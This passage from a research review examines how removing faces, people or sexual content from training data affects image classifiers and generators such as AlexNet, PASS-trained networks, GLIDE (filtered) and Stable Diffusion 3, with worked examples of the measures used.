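The text-only models in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, made the worst animations, but this is weak evidence that images would have helped them because they were also weaker models in general. Llama had particular trouble following the procedure, and it changed its answers unusually often when asked to review them. The scores also don't fall into separate text-only and multimodal groups. In choosing positions, GPT-3.5 was less than one percentage point behind the multimodal GPT-4o mini, but almost 15 points ahead of Llama.

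*Being-M0.5* (2025) includes a fairer comparison, between two versions of the same model for generating human movement. Only one version had a training stage that connected text, visual clips and movement. That version scored 5.79 instead of 7.05 on a measure of the difference between generated and real movements, where lower is better. It matched the written descriptions only slightly better, with the right description ranked first for 20.6 per cent of its movements instead of 19.8 per cent. The visual clips seem to have made the movements more realistic without making them follow the text much better. But both versions had learned from recorded human movement, so neither lacked data on how people move.

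For language models that have not learned from such recordings, the matched comparisons do not test moving a figure. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models with vision did not outperform text-only ones on questions about the senses, and those tested by Singh and colleagues were no better at counting shapes from code. Singh and colleagues also ran their probes on captions of real photographs, in case the artificial shapes had put the models at a disadvantage, and again found no more visual structure in the models that had learned from pictures. If the same is true of movement, adding photographs to a language model's training would do little to improve how it moves a figure's shoulder, at least when the instructions are text.

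## Image recognition trained without faces or people

Few of the comparisons between text-only and multimodal models could isolate the effect of pictures, but image-recognition networks allow a cleaner experiment. These networks learn to sort pictures into categories and need no language. Researchers can train one on the usual photographs and a second on the same set without the photographs that show faces or people. The second network still learns from pictures of dogs, chairs and kitchens, so its training lacks only faces or people.

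### Taking the faces out of ImageNet

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, did this with AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. (This is not the Xu who led the study of word ratings.) They began with ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs. A face-detection program screened the images, and then two people separately looked for faces of humans or other primates, and for artworks, cartoons and objects with human-like features. Faces counted even if they were upside down or partly hidden, and the researchers removed an image if either person objected to it. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 images left, about half the usual number. This left 662,619 training photographs, about half of the original total, in 736 categories.

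The network was trained without faces, but it may still have seen bodies. The raters looked only for faces, so a photograph of a pair of hands or of someone walking away could have stayed in the training data.

The comparison network was a standard AlexNet trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its training set included faces but also had almost twice as many pictures, so faces were not the only difference between the two networks. The extra pictures seem to have made little difference overall. When the researchers later tested both networks on 205 other categories, average accuracy was 67.4 per cent for the network trained without faces and 68.6 per cent for the one trained with them, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

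### Teaching the network to recognise faces

AlexNet passes a picture through five layers of filters, and each filter responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs. The fifth layer applies 256 filters, called channels, at 13 × 13 positions, so it outputs 43,264 numbers for each picture. Three more layers normally turn these numbers into a category. Xu and colleagues replaced those three layers with a new classifier and trained it for two tasks.

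In one task, the classifier learned to sort pictures into 204 kinds of object and one category of faces, from 70 examples of each. In the other, it learned to identify 133 people from 250 photographs of each person, and the researchers tested it on another 50 of each. They repeated both tasks with ResNet-18, a deeper network.

| Task | AlexNet, no faces | Normal AlexNet | ResNet-18, no faces | Normal ResNet-18 |
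|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face as a face | 86.5% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Identifying one of 133 people | 69.3% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 59.8% |

Guessing would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time in the first task and 0.75 per cent in the second. The AlexNet trained without faces missed more than twice as many faces as the normal one (13.5 against 6.1 per cent), but it was 3.4 points better at telling people apart. That difference was small but statistically significant, and ResNet-18 showed a larger one in the same direction.

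However, the classifier had been trained on faces before these tests, 70 in the first task and 33,250 (133 × 250) in the second. It was also much larger than the probes described earlier. Its first layer connected 43,264 inputs to 4,096 outputs and had about 177 million adjustable numbers. The scores therefore show how readily a program can learn about faces using filters developed for other things, not what the network had encoded about faces beforehand.

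### Responses to faces before the classifier was trained

Xu and colleagues also measured how channels in both networks responded to faces, a test that required no training on faces. They looked for channels in the last filter layer that responded more strongly to faces than to any of the 204 kinds of object. The normal AlexNet had four and the face-deprived one had two. They measured each channel's selectivity by dividing its average response to faces by its response to the kind of object that activated it most. This ratio averaged 3.63 in the normal network and 1.29 in the deprived one.

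A second measure takes all the categories into account:

*S* = (Σ *r*ᵢ / *n*)² / (Σ *r*ᵢ² / *n*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the channel's response to category *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of categories. A channel that responded equally to all 205 categories would score 1, and one that responded only to faces would score 1/205, or about 0.005. The averages were 0.25 for the normal network and 0.71 for the deprived one, so the deprived network's "face channels" also responded to many other categories. Five more copies of the deprived network, each trained from a new random starting point, also had one or two such channels, again less selective than those in the normal network.

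People recognise faces much less well when they are upside down, and this inversion effect is larger for faces than for other objects. Psychologists usually explain that people process an upright face as a whole, using the arrangement of its features, and that inversion disrupts this. The normal AlexNet's face channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to the same faces inverted, while the deprived network's showed no significant difference. The test used only 20 faces, so it could have missed a small effect in the deprived network, but the difference between the two networks was itself significant.

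The researchers also compared faces with bowling pins, a category that neither network had learned. For each pair of pictures, they correlated the average responses of the 256 channels. In the deprived network, faces resembled bowling pins more, and each other less, than in the normal network. The resemblance among bowling pins was nearly the same in both. Without faces in its training data, the deprived network encoded a face much as it encoded any other unfamiliar object.

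### Why a less distinctive code can help to tell people apart

A network with weaker face channels is better at identifying people, which Xu and colleagues explain by the distances between pictures in the network's representation. The invented numbers below place a bowling pin and photographs of two people, Ann and Ben, on a single scale.

| Picture | Normal network | Network trained without faces |
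|---|---|---|
| Bowling pin | 10 | 30 |
| Ann | 80 | 50 |
| Ben | 84 | 62 |

In the normal network, Ann's and Ben's faces are at least 70 units from the pin and 4 units from each other. In the deprived network, the nearer face is 20 units from the pin, and the two faces are 12 units apart. The deprived network therefore gives a classifier less room for error in separating faces from objects, but more in separating Ann from Ben.

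This works only if different photographs of the same person stay close together. Suppose Ann's and Ben's photographs each vary by 3 units in either direction. In the normal network, Ann's range from 77 to 83 and Ben's from 81 to 87, so they overlap. In the deprived network, the ranges are 47 to 53 and 59 to 65, which do not overlap. The advantage would disappear if this variation tripled along with the distance between Ann and Ben. Xu and colleagues measured the overall spread of face photographs but did not separate the spread due to identity from the spread due to lighting, pose or expression, so their explanation is plausible but incomplete.

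Another possible reason is how the normal network was trained. ImageNet contains many faces but has no category for them. Telling people apart doesn't help a network label a picture "hammock", so the training may have favoured filters that respond to all faces alike. Training a network to identify people would instead favour filters that distinguish faces. The result therefore doesn't mean that experience of faces generally makes a system worse at telling them apart. Xu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that such experience might improve this ability, because it made the face channels respond to a smaller region of the picture, although their own scores suggest the opposite.

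### Face selectivity in networks with no training at all

Xu and colleagues conclude that the face channels developed from experience with other objects, whose features a network can recombine to represent a face. To establish this, they would have needed to check whether an untrained network already responds selectively to faces. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found that it does. They filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers and showed it grey-scale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The last filter layer has 43,264 units, each of which is one channel at one position. Across 100 such networks, an average of 250 of these units per network responded significantly more to faces than to every other kind of picture.

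The units' response fell when the researchers scrambled the face, so they weren't just responding to eyes or patches of skin. They also responded to sets of faces that had played no role in choosing them. Such units probably arise because faces have a simple, regular layout, which some filters in a large random set will happen to match. Baek and colleagues also tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for 39 of them, including gazanias, which are round, daisy-like flowers. Categories whose pictures produced responses similar to one another in the network tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). A random network can therefore favour faces without encoding anything about people as such.

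Training on pictures without faces reduced this selectivity. Baek and colleagues trained networks on 500 ImageNet categories from which they had excluded recognisable faces, on the full ImageNet, and on ImageNet with a category of faces added. Selectivity fell below its untrained level after training without faces and rose above it when the face category was added. It also fell with the full ImageNet, where faces appear but have no label. This fits the idea that a network learns to separate faces from other things mainly when doing so helps with its task.

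Training reduced the number of face-selective units in every case, even when it included labelled faces. In this comparison, the untrained networks had 4,267 such units, those trained without faces had 2,452, and those trained with labelled faces had 3,585. The units that remained after training with labelled faces were more selective on average, and a simple classifier detected faces better using them than using the units from untrained networks.

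The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Baek and colleagues' results suggest that weak face selectivity may have been present in Xu and colleagues' network before it was trained on objects, rather than created by that training. But the two groups measured selectivity differently. Xu and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions and compared faces with 204 kinds of object, while Baek and colleagues treated each position as a separate unit and, in their main test, used only four kinds of object. Baek and colleagues also found that their face-selective units were not concentrated in particular channels, so averaging might have hidden them.

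Findings on the inversion effect also conflict. Baek and colleagues found it in untrained networks, while Xu and colleagues found none in a network trained without faces and attributed its absence to the network's lack of experience with them. Both findings could be correct if training on objects removes the effect. Part of the effect in untrained networks may also come from how the researchers chose the units. A unit chosen because it responds strongly to ordinary, upright faces will probably respond less to almost any rearrangement of them.

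It is also better to compare a face-deprived network's accuracy with that of an untrained network than with chance. Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an untrained network's responses to a few dozen pictures of each kind of object, and it could then tell new faces from the other pictures. It succeeded even when it used only units that responded most to hands, horns, flowers or chairs. A simple classifier can therefore separate faces from a handful of other things without any training of the network itself. Identifying a face among 205 categories is much harder, and random filters would probably do far worse at it, as they did with ImageNet photographs in the drawing experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

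### Monkeys and people who have never seen a face

Biologists have asked the same question about brains. Monkeys and humans have brain regions that respond more to faces than to other things, and researchers disagree about whether these regions are innate or require experience. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which researchers wore masks while raising macaques for their first year. The monkeys saw the researchers' hands and bodies but not their faces, and room dividers hid the other monkeys in the colony. Brain scans then found the usual regions for hands, bodies and scenes, but none for faces. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of monkeys raised normally.

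According to Xu and colleagues, scans of monkeys raised without seeing faces showed weak and variable face-selective activity in the part of the brain where the face regions normally are. They also cite a 2008 study by Sugita, in which monkeys raised the same way could still distinguish faces from objects and from one another. This resembles the face-deprived AlexNet, which performed well with only weakly selective channels. The resemblance is loose, because a monkey's brain has connections within and between its layers that AlexNet lacks, and because a monkey is born with a brain that evolved among faces.

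The evidence from blind people seems to contradict the evidence from monkeys, which suggests that monkeys need to see faces to develop a brain region selective for faces. Baek and colleagues cite studies that found such a region in adults blind from birth, in the part of the brain that normally handles vision.

Baek and colleagues' networks suggest a possible answer. Random wiring produced some face selectivity, training on labelled faces strengthened it, and training on images without faces weakened it. On this account, the monkeys raised by masked carers resemble the network trained without faces, because their visual system adapted to everything except faces. Blind people would be closer to the untrained network, because visual experience has not changed their original wiring.

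However, blind people have had plenty of experience with faces despite never having seen one, whereas the face-deprived network had none. They have touched their own faces and other people's, heard voices, and learned a good deal about appearance from language, as the studies of animals and colours showed. Any of this could have shaped the region. The finding is therefore good evidence that a face region does not require sight, but weak evidence that it requires no experience of faces.

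### Photographs without people

The face experiments did not show what happens when a network learns from no pictures of people at all. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built a training set with almost no pictures of people. They wanted a replacement for ImageNet because large image collections contain photographs of people who never agreed to their use.

The researchers who built PASS started with about 100 million photographs from Flickr and chose the 17 million with a suitable licence. Discarding images that were corrupted or showed a single colour left 10 million. One program then removed pictures with faces and another removed pictures with people or body parts, leaving 6 million. After limiting each photographer to 80 pictures and drawing a random sample, the researchers paid annotators to check the result by eye. PASS is about the size of ImageNet. The paper gives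 its size as 1.28 million images in some places and 1.4 million in others.

After automatic filtering, annotators checked the remaining images for people and for personal information such as names and signatures. They flagged about 2 per cent, mostly for licence plates. Asano and colleagues then checked two samples of 1,000 annotated images and found two minor cases that the annotators had missed. At that rate, the whole set would contain over a thousand such images, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate and may not have shown people. PASS is therefore nearly, but probably not completely, free of people.

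The pictures have no labels, so the researchers trained the network to match altered copies of the same image, as Sharma and colleagues did with drawings. They then trained the whole network further on photographs with labelled people and tested it on two tasks. In person detection, the network must draw a box around each person. In dense pose estimation, it must match the visible parts of a person's body to points on a three-dimensional model of the body's surface.

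Both scores run from 0 to 100 and reward a network for finding more people with fewer false alarms. For boxes, the researchers measure the overlap with a box that a person has drawn:

overlap = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

If the correct box is 100 units wide and 200 high, and the network's box is the same size but 20 units too far to the right, the overlap is (80 × 200) / (120 × 200) = 0.67. The score averages the results for ten minimum overlaps, from 0.5 to 0.95. This box would count as correct for the four lowest and as an error for the other six.

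| Pictures used in the first stage of training | Person detection | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet, with people removed automatically | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Flickr photographs, 57% with people | 55.6 | – |
| PASS | 55.5 | 64.9 |

Removing people from the training photographs made almost no difference to the results. The most useful comparison is between PASS and the unfiltered Flickr photographs, because the researchers chose both sets from the same source and in much the same way, apart from the filtering. Asano and colleagues could train each network only once, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful.

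However, these networks had seen many people before they were tested. The further training for person detection used 118,000 photographs containing 850,000 labelled objects, including people. For dense pose, it used 32,000 photographs with 99,000 people. With that much material, a network could make up for almost anything missing from the first stage. Earlier research had found that the first stage hardly helps a network locate joints and other key points of the body when all the available labels are used.

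To make the first stage matter more, Asano and colleagues repeated the key-point task with only 5 per cent of the labels, about 2,000 people in 1,000 photographs. A network that started from random settings scored 25.9. One that had first learned from PASS scored 40.0, slightly more than the 39.7 scored by one that had learned from ImageNet with its labels. The first stage therefore helped as much without people in the images as with them. To find elbows and knees, a network seems to need mostly general filters, such as those for edges, outlines and textures, which it can learn just as well from trees and furniture.

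The results differ a little when the network is kept fixed. In one such test, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on four pictures for each category of Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, including people. The score was 57.6 with PASS and 59.8 with the unfiltered Flickr photographs. For ImageNet, it was 61.9 without people and 64.9 with them. These scores are averages over all the categories, so they don't show whether the drop came from recognising people less well. Removing people from ImageNet also left fewer pictures of everything else, which could explain part of the ImageNet gap.

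Asano and colleagues recommend PASS only for the first stage of training. They point out that a system trained on PASS alone could not learn to recognise human poses, because the dataset contains none.

### Videos with the people erased

Deleting every picture with a person in it also deletes the surroundings in which people usually appear. In *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023) kept the surroundings and erased the people. They took 1,000 clips of each of 150 human actions from Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips. One program outlined the people in every frame, and another filled in the gaps with a plausible background. Three reviewers checked 600 of the clips and found that the people had completely disappeared from 96.3 per cent of them. The people who remained were too small, or too mixed up in a crowd, to identify.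 Some clips also contained a blurred outline that could reveal a person's shape.

The researchers trained a network on these clips in two stages. It first learned to fill in missing parts of the video, with 90 per cent of each frame hidden. It then learned to name the action with the person absent. If a clip had originally shown someone playing the piano, the network would have had to recognise the action from the piano. Finally, the researchers trained and tested the network on six other collections of videos, which showed real people. They tried both retraining the whole network and training only a final layer while keeping the rest fixed. The table gives the average accuracy over the six collections.

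| Videos used in the first two stages | Whole network retrained | Only the final layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 68.1% | 48.4% |
| People erased | 65.6% | 42.4% |
| Virtual people only | 64.5% | 42.9% |
| People erased, plus virtual people | 67.0% | 47.9% |
| None | 15.1% | – |

Erasing the people lowered scores by 2.5 points when the whole network later learned from real people, but by 6 points when only the final layer did. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that later training hides the effects of training without people. When the whole network is retrained on thousands of people, the test mainly measures how good a starting point it had. Testing with all but the final layer fixed comes closer to measuring what the network already encoded, though the final layer has still learned from videos of people.

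A network can name actions well without encoding much about people. With only the final layer trained, the network that had learned from videos with the people erased correctly named 84.5 per cent of the actions in UCF101, a collection of YouTube clips, compared with 91.4 per cent for the one that had learned from real people. Many of these actions can be recognised from the place or the objects. Diving48 removes that shortcut because it consists entirely of competitive dives against similar backgrounds, so a network has to distinguish 48 kinds of dive by how the body moves. On Diving48, the two networks scored only 17.8 and 19.9 per cent respectively, so without retraining of its earlier layers, even the one that had learned from real people encoded little that could distinguish one dive from another.

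The virtual people in the table are computer-generated figures performing various actions. When Zhong and colleagues added them to the second stage of training on the erased videos, the average with a fixed network rose from 42.4 to 47.9 per cent, nearly as high as with real people. On Diving48, the result was 21.9 per cent, slightly higher than with real people. The erased videos probably supplied the settings and objects, while the virtual figures supplied moving bodies. But adding the figures also roughly doubled the number of videos in the second stage, so part of the improvement may have come from more training.

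## Image generators trained with people filtered out

The networks trained on PASS could find people once researchers had given them some labelled examples. A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description called a prompt, has a harder task because it has to produce an image of a person, usually without any further training on what its developers removed.

### From captions to pictures

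The generators discussed here learn by removing noise. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) explains the method for a model built at OpenAI. The training program takes a captioned picture from the internet, adds random noise ε, and gives the model the noisy picture and the caption. The model predicts the noise as ε̂, and the penalty is the average of (ε − ε̂)² over the whole picture. When noise hides most of the picture, the caption "a corgi in a bow tie" still makes some shapes far more likely than others, so a model that connects words with shapes gets a lower penalty. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, in many small steps, removes the noise it predicts.

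Nichol and colleagues then trained the model further with a fifth of the captions left blank, so that it could also make predictions without a caption. This allows a technique called guidance, which exaggerates the caption's influence:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + *s* × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

If the model predicts 0.2 for one value without the caption and 0.3 with it, and *s* is 3, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. Human judges preferred pictures made this way, but guidance also exaggerates any stereotypes the model associates with the caption.

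A program that recognises people can use any clues that are sufficient, such as a head above a pair of shoulders, but a generator has to produce every part of the picture. GLIDE first generates a picture of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers that have to fit together. A second model enlarges it to 256 × 256. A standing figure that fills the small picture from top to bottom has a hand only six or seven pixels long, so the second model has to generate most of the detail in the fingers. The penalty is probably also a poor way to train a model on the number of fingers, because it is an average over the whole picture and a sixth finger changes it very little.

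Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators, included a generated hand with nine fingers in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), its statement to the US House of Representatives. The company explained that the model had learned that a hand is a flesh-coloured thing with "some number of appendages". It had an interest in this explanation because it was arguing that its models don't copy stored pictures, but the explanation fits how such models learn. So even a generator trained on many pictures of people can get their anatomy wrong.

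### GLIDE without people

OpenAI withheld its full GLIDE model because the model could have made convincing fake pictures of people easy to produce. It instead removed pictures of people from the training data and released a smaller model trained on the rest, GLIDE (filtered), with 300 million parameters.

To build the filter, Nichol and colleagues collected yes-or-no labels for whether several thousand pictures showed people. They cut three overlapping or adjacent squares from each picture, used CLIP to convert each square to a list of numbers, and averaged the lists. CLIP, the program that Sharma and colleagues used to score drawings, had itself learned from pictures of people. Nichol and colleagues then fitted a classifier to the averages and set it to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures with people. An early version missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden, but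 switching to a version of CLIP that processes pictures in finer detail fixed this in the cases they had noticed.

The researchers tested the filter on another 1,024 pictures and found no people in those it let through. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if all 1,024 had passed, up to about 0.3 per cent of the pictures the filter lets through could still contain someone, at 95 per cent confidence. According to OpenAI's model card, about 67 million captioned pictures were left after filtering, so some 200,000 of them could have shown people. Like PASS, the dataset probably still contained some pictures of people.

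Any images of people left after filtering were too few to matter in OpenAI's tests. Nichol and colleagues tried prompts designed to defeat the filtering and never got a recognisable picture of a person. The prompts in the paper's Appendix F include "a happy person". The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or score the results, so the evidence is informal, but it clearly suggests that the model could not draw people.

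Appendix F also describes combining GLIDE (filtered) with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered pictures. At each step, CLIP measured how well the unfinished picture matched the prompt, and the program adjusted the picture to improve the match. The combination produced some face-like objects and some recognisable facial expressions. GLIDE had learned almost nothing about faces, so this information must have come mainly from CLIP. The same program often produced more recognisable pictures with a generator trained on ImageNet, which contains many people. This suggests that a generator needs its own examples of people, not just guidance from a program that recognises them, although the two generators also differed in other ways.

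GLIDE (filtered) still reflected associations about gender after images of people were filtered out of its training data. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". A model can learn such associations from captions and pictures of objects, much as the network trained on videos with the people erased could learn about actions from the settings where they took place. According to the model card, removing people also limits the model's knowledge of the world, especially of concepts that involve people.

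Some of the model's other weaknesses probably had nothing to do with people. It drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, though the filters had not targeted either. Nichol and colleagues suggest that having less data was responsible. The filtered pictures also came from a largely different collection, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of removing people.

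OpenAI did not publish the usual test scores for GLIDE (filtered) because most of those tests require pictures of people. One of them, FID, compares the overall statistics of pictures generated from a standard set of captions with those of real photographs. The full GLIDE model scored 12.24 (lower is better). A model that cannot draw people would score badly even if it drew everything else perfectly. Researchers could leave out the captions that mention people, but then the test would no longer measure how the model depicts them. The model card describes evaluating such models as an open area of research.

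### Which people remain after filtering

OpenAI kept people in the training data of its next generator, DALL-E 2, and removed violent and sexual pictures instead. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the filtering changed which people the model learned from. To check the filters, it trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the original data drew more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

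OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggests that the original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. OpenAI made the filters strict on purpose, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. They removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

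The change in the captions seems too small to explain the change in the pictures. If equal numbers of captions had contained "woman" and "man", filtering would have lowered the share with "woman" only from 50 to 47.8 per cent (86 / 180). The filters may have removed far more women from some settings than from others, which an average would not show. Guidance could also have turned a modest imbalance into a large one, but OpenAI's account doesn't test either explanation.

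OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and a filter removes 40 of the pictures of women and 10 of the pictures of men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Pictures after filtering | 60 (40%) | 90 (60%) |
| Weight (share before / share after) | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |
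| Pictures × weight | 75 | 75 |

The training program multiplies the penalty for each picture by its weight. A picture of a woman then changes the model's parameters as much as 1.25 unweighted pictures would, so the two groups have equal influence again.

A real dataset has too many kinds of picture to list, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the weights. The classifier received equal numbers of pictures from the original and filtered datasets and estimated the probability *p* that a picture came from the original. The weight is *p* / (1 − *p*). In the example, a picture of a woman has *p* = 50 / (50 + 40) = 0.56, which gives the same weight of 1.25.

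OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories and not the filter's exact rule. A classifier that had learned the exact rule would be useless because it would give all the remaining pictures the same weight. Every picture that passes the filter is in both datasets, and filtering increases each one's share of the dataset by the same factor.

With the new weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" changed by only about 1 per cent, with one falling and the other rising. After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the problem. The weights were meant only to restore the balance of the original data, and the original model already favoured men, so the fine-tuned model did not necessarily draw as many female as male chief executives.

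Reweighting also can't replace what is missing. In the example, 60 pictures of women count as 75 but still contain only 60 pictures' worth of faces, clothes and poses. If a filter removed every picture of a woman lying down, there would be no such pictures left to reweight. OpenAI's experiment measured who appeared in the pictures, not whether their bodies were correct, so it doesn't show how this kind of gap affects anatomy.

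### Stable Diffusion and the missing bodies

Stability AI removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to choose between preventing pictures of children and preventing pornographic ones. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter, trained the model further, and reported better anatomy and hands.

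This improvement is the best evidence from Stability AI that strict filtering can harm the drawing of bodies, but the company gave no measurements and had also added data and training. The new filter still removed adult content but kept pictures that the old one had removed by mistake, presumably including many of clothed people. If the new filter caused the improvement, the earlier problem was at least partly a shortage of pictures of people in general, not only of nude people.

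A much more public failure followed in June 2024. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* presented a model with 2 billion parameters and claimed that it generated realistic hands and faces. Within days, users were posting pictures of badly distorted people. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* describes three-legged figures and arms that merge into legs, and 404 Media reported women with upside-down bodies. Some of the prompts that failed were ordinary, such as "photograph of a person napping in a living room" in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). People lying on grass became the best-known example.

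Users shared the worst pictures, so these reports don't show how often the model failed. One user reported getting one decent picture in 20 attempts, but that was only one person's estimate. Stability AI confirmed the problem a few weeks later in its *License Update*, which acknowledges "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and with words that were too rare in the training data. The statement doesn't mention the filtering of nude pictures.

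PetaPixel, citing Ars Technica, reported that some users blamed Stability AI's censorship of sexual material. The idea is reasonable, because nude figures show how limbs join the body, which clothes and bedding hide. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, confirms that the company filtered out explicit content. But the company also removed near-duplicates and pictures with low predicted scores for beauty, and any of the three filters could have changed how the remaining pictures showed people.

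The beauty filter is a plausible cause that users' explanation leaves out. A snapshot of someone asleep on a sofa is probably less likely to score highly than a posed portrait, so this filter could have made reclining bodies rarer, clothed or nude. Removing duplicates is a less likely cause. When OpenAI removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of its own dataset, human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the remaining data, although that test was not specifically about bodies.

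The failures with lying figures also don't clearly favour one explanation. Many photographs show clothed people lying on grass, so a model shouldn't need nude pictures to learn the pose. But a strict filter for sexual content might wrongly remove many pictures of people on beds and beaches. Either way, a model that had learned mostly from upright people would have little basis for drawing a horizontal torso.

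The cause might not have been filtering. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was a small model in a family that ranged up to 8 billion parameters, and its size could have affected how it drew poses. According to Stability AI's model card, the company trained it on 1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 30 million chosen partly for their beauty. This fine-tuning could also have affected poses. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports that the later model, released in October 2024, could draw that scene. The article doesn't describe what had changed in the training data, so the improvement doesn't show whether filtering caused the earlier problem.

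### Different gaps, different errors

The three cases involve different kinds of gap, and the evidence for their effects is not equally strong.

| Model | What filtering removed | Effect on pictures of people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (filtered) | Nearly all people | None recognisable | OpenAI's trial prompts, without scores |
| GLIDE models trained to test DALL-E 2's filters | Sexual and violent pictures, affecting women more than men | Fewer women | Two models with the same settings, plus caption counts |
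| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Explicit, low-scoring and duplicate pictures | Distorted bodies, especially lying down | Users' examples and the company's admission, but no test of the cause |

When almost all people are missing from the training data, the model has nothing to build a person from. When filtering only lowers the proportion of women, the model can still draw them but does so less often, and reweighting the data can correct this. A model trained without a particular view of the body would probably draw people well in common poses and badly in others. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shows this pattern, but a different fault might also produce it.

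Filtering one group of people out of training data can also change how a generator depicts those who remain. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, trained generators on two public datasets with and without automatic removal of pictures of children, a measure that child-safety organisations recommend. The filtering unintentionally made the women generated for "woman" and "mother" older, and made playgrounds harder to generate. A model learns what "mother" looks like from all the pictures captioned with that word, and removing those with children probably also removes many of the younger mothers.

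Besides the pictures that the filter missed, these models had some indirect exposure to children. Creţu and colleagues followed the usual practice of training only the part that turns noise into a picture. They took the parts that process the prompt and compress the picture from existing models, whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. Stable Diffusion 3 also used ready-made versions of such parts. Removing something from a generator's own training set therefore doesn't guarantee that no other part of the system has learned from it, just as CLIP gave GLIDE (filtered) some access to faces.

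The experiment measured age and subject matter but not anatomy. To test the users' explanation for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, researchers would need to train three otherwise identical generators, one on all the data, one without nude pictures and one without an equal number of pictures of clothed people, and then count the errors in each pose. They would also need to replace the removed pictures with others, to distinguish the effect of fewer people from the effect of less data. No published experiment of this kind is easy to find.

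Recent studies have instead measured anatomical errors in finished generators. For *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025), Ma, Cao and colleagues had annotators mark normal and malformed figures in 4,700 pictures, then trained a detector on the results. When they gave 500 prompts about people to four popular generators, the detector found distortions such as extra limbs, missing fingers and fused body parts in nearly half of the resulting pictures. The study did not compare training sets, but errors this common make a distorted body alone poor evidence that a developer filtered nude pictures from the training data.

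Further training can also reduce such errors without changing the original dataset. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes training a generator on pairs of pictures, one of which has an artificial defect such as an extra finger or a malformed face, so that the model learns to favour the other. This substantially lowered the share of pictures with anatomical errors on new prompts, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. Ordinary training penalises an extra finger very little, but in these pairs the defect is the main difference between the two pictures. Errors in hands and faces therefore seem to come partly from what the training rewards, not only from missing pictures.

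## Predicting what people will choose

Text-only models have much better material on what people do than on how people look. Novels, court reports, advice columns and economics textbooks describe many choices, usually with the reasons for them. But a model learns about behavior as writers describe it, and writers seldom mention the small decisions people make without much thought, which is another case of reporting bias. Researchers can check a model's predictions against psychologists' large records of choices people really made.

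### One gamble, two sensible answers

Many of these records come from gambles. Suppose someone must choose between 30 dollars for certain and a 40 per cent chance of 80 dollars. The gamble's expected value, the average winnings over many plays, is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0 = 32 dollars. A person who always maximises expected value takes the gamble. A cautious person might take the 30 dollars instead, because the gamble pays nothing six times out of ten.

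Economists describe such caution with a utility function, in which each extra dollar adds slightly less utility than the one before. If *x* dollars have a utility of *x*⁰·⁹, the certain 30 dollars have a utility of 21.4 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × 51.6 = 20.6, so even this mild caution favours the certain money. Neither choice is a mistake, so the probabilities and payoffs alone aren't enough to predict what people will do. A model also has to encode how cautious people usually are.

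### Predictions and real choices

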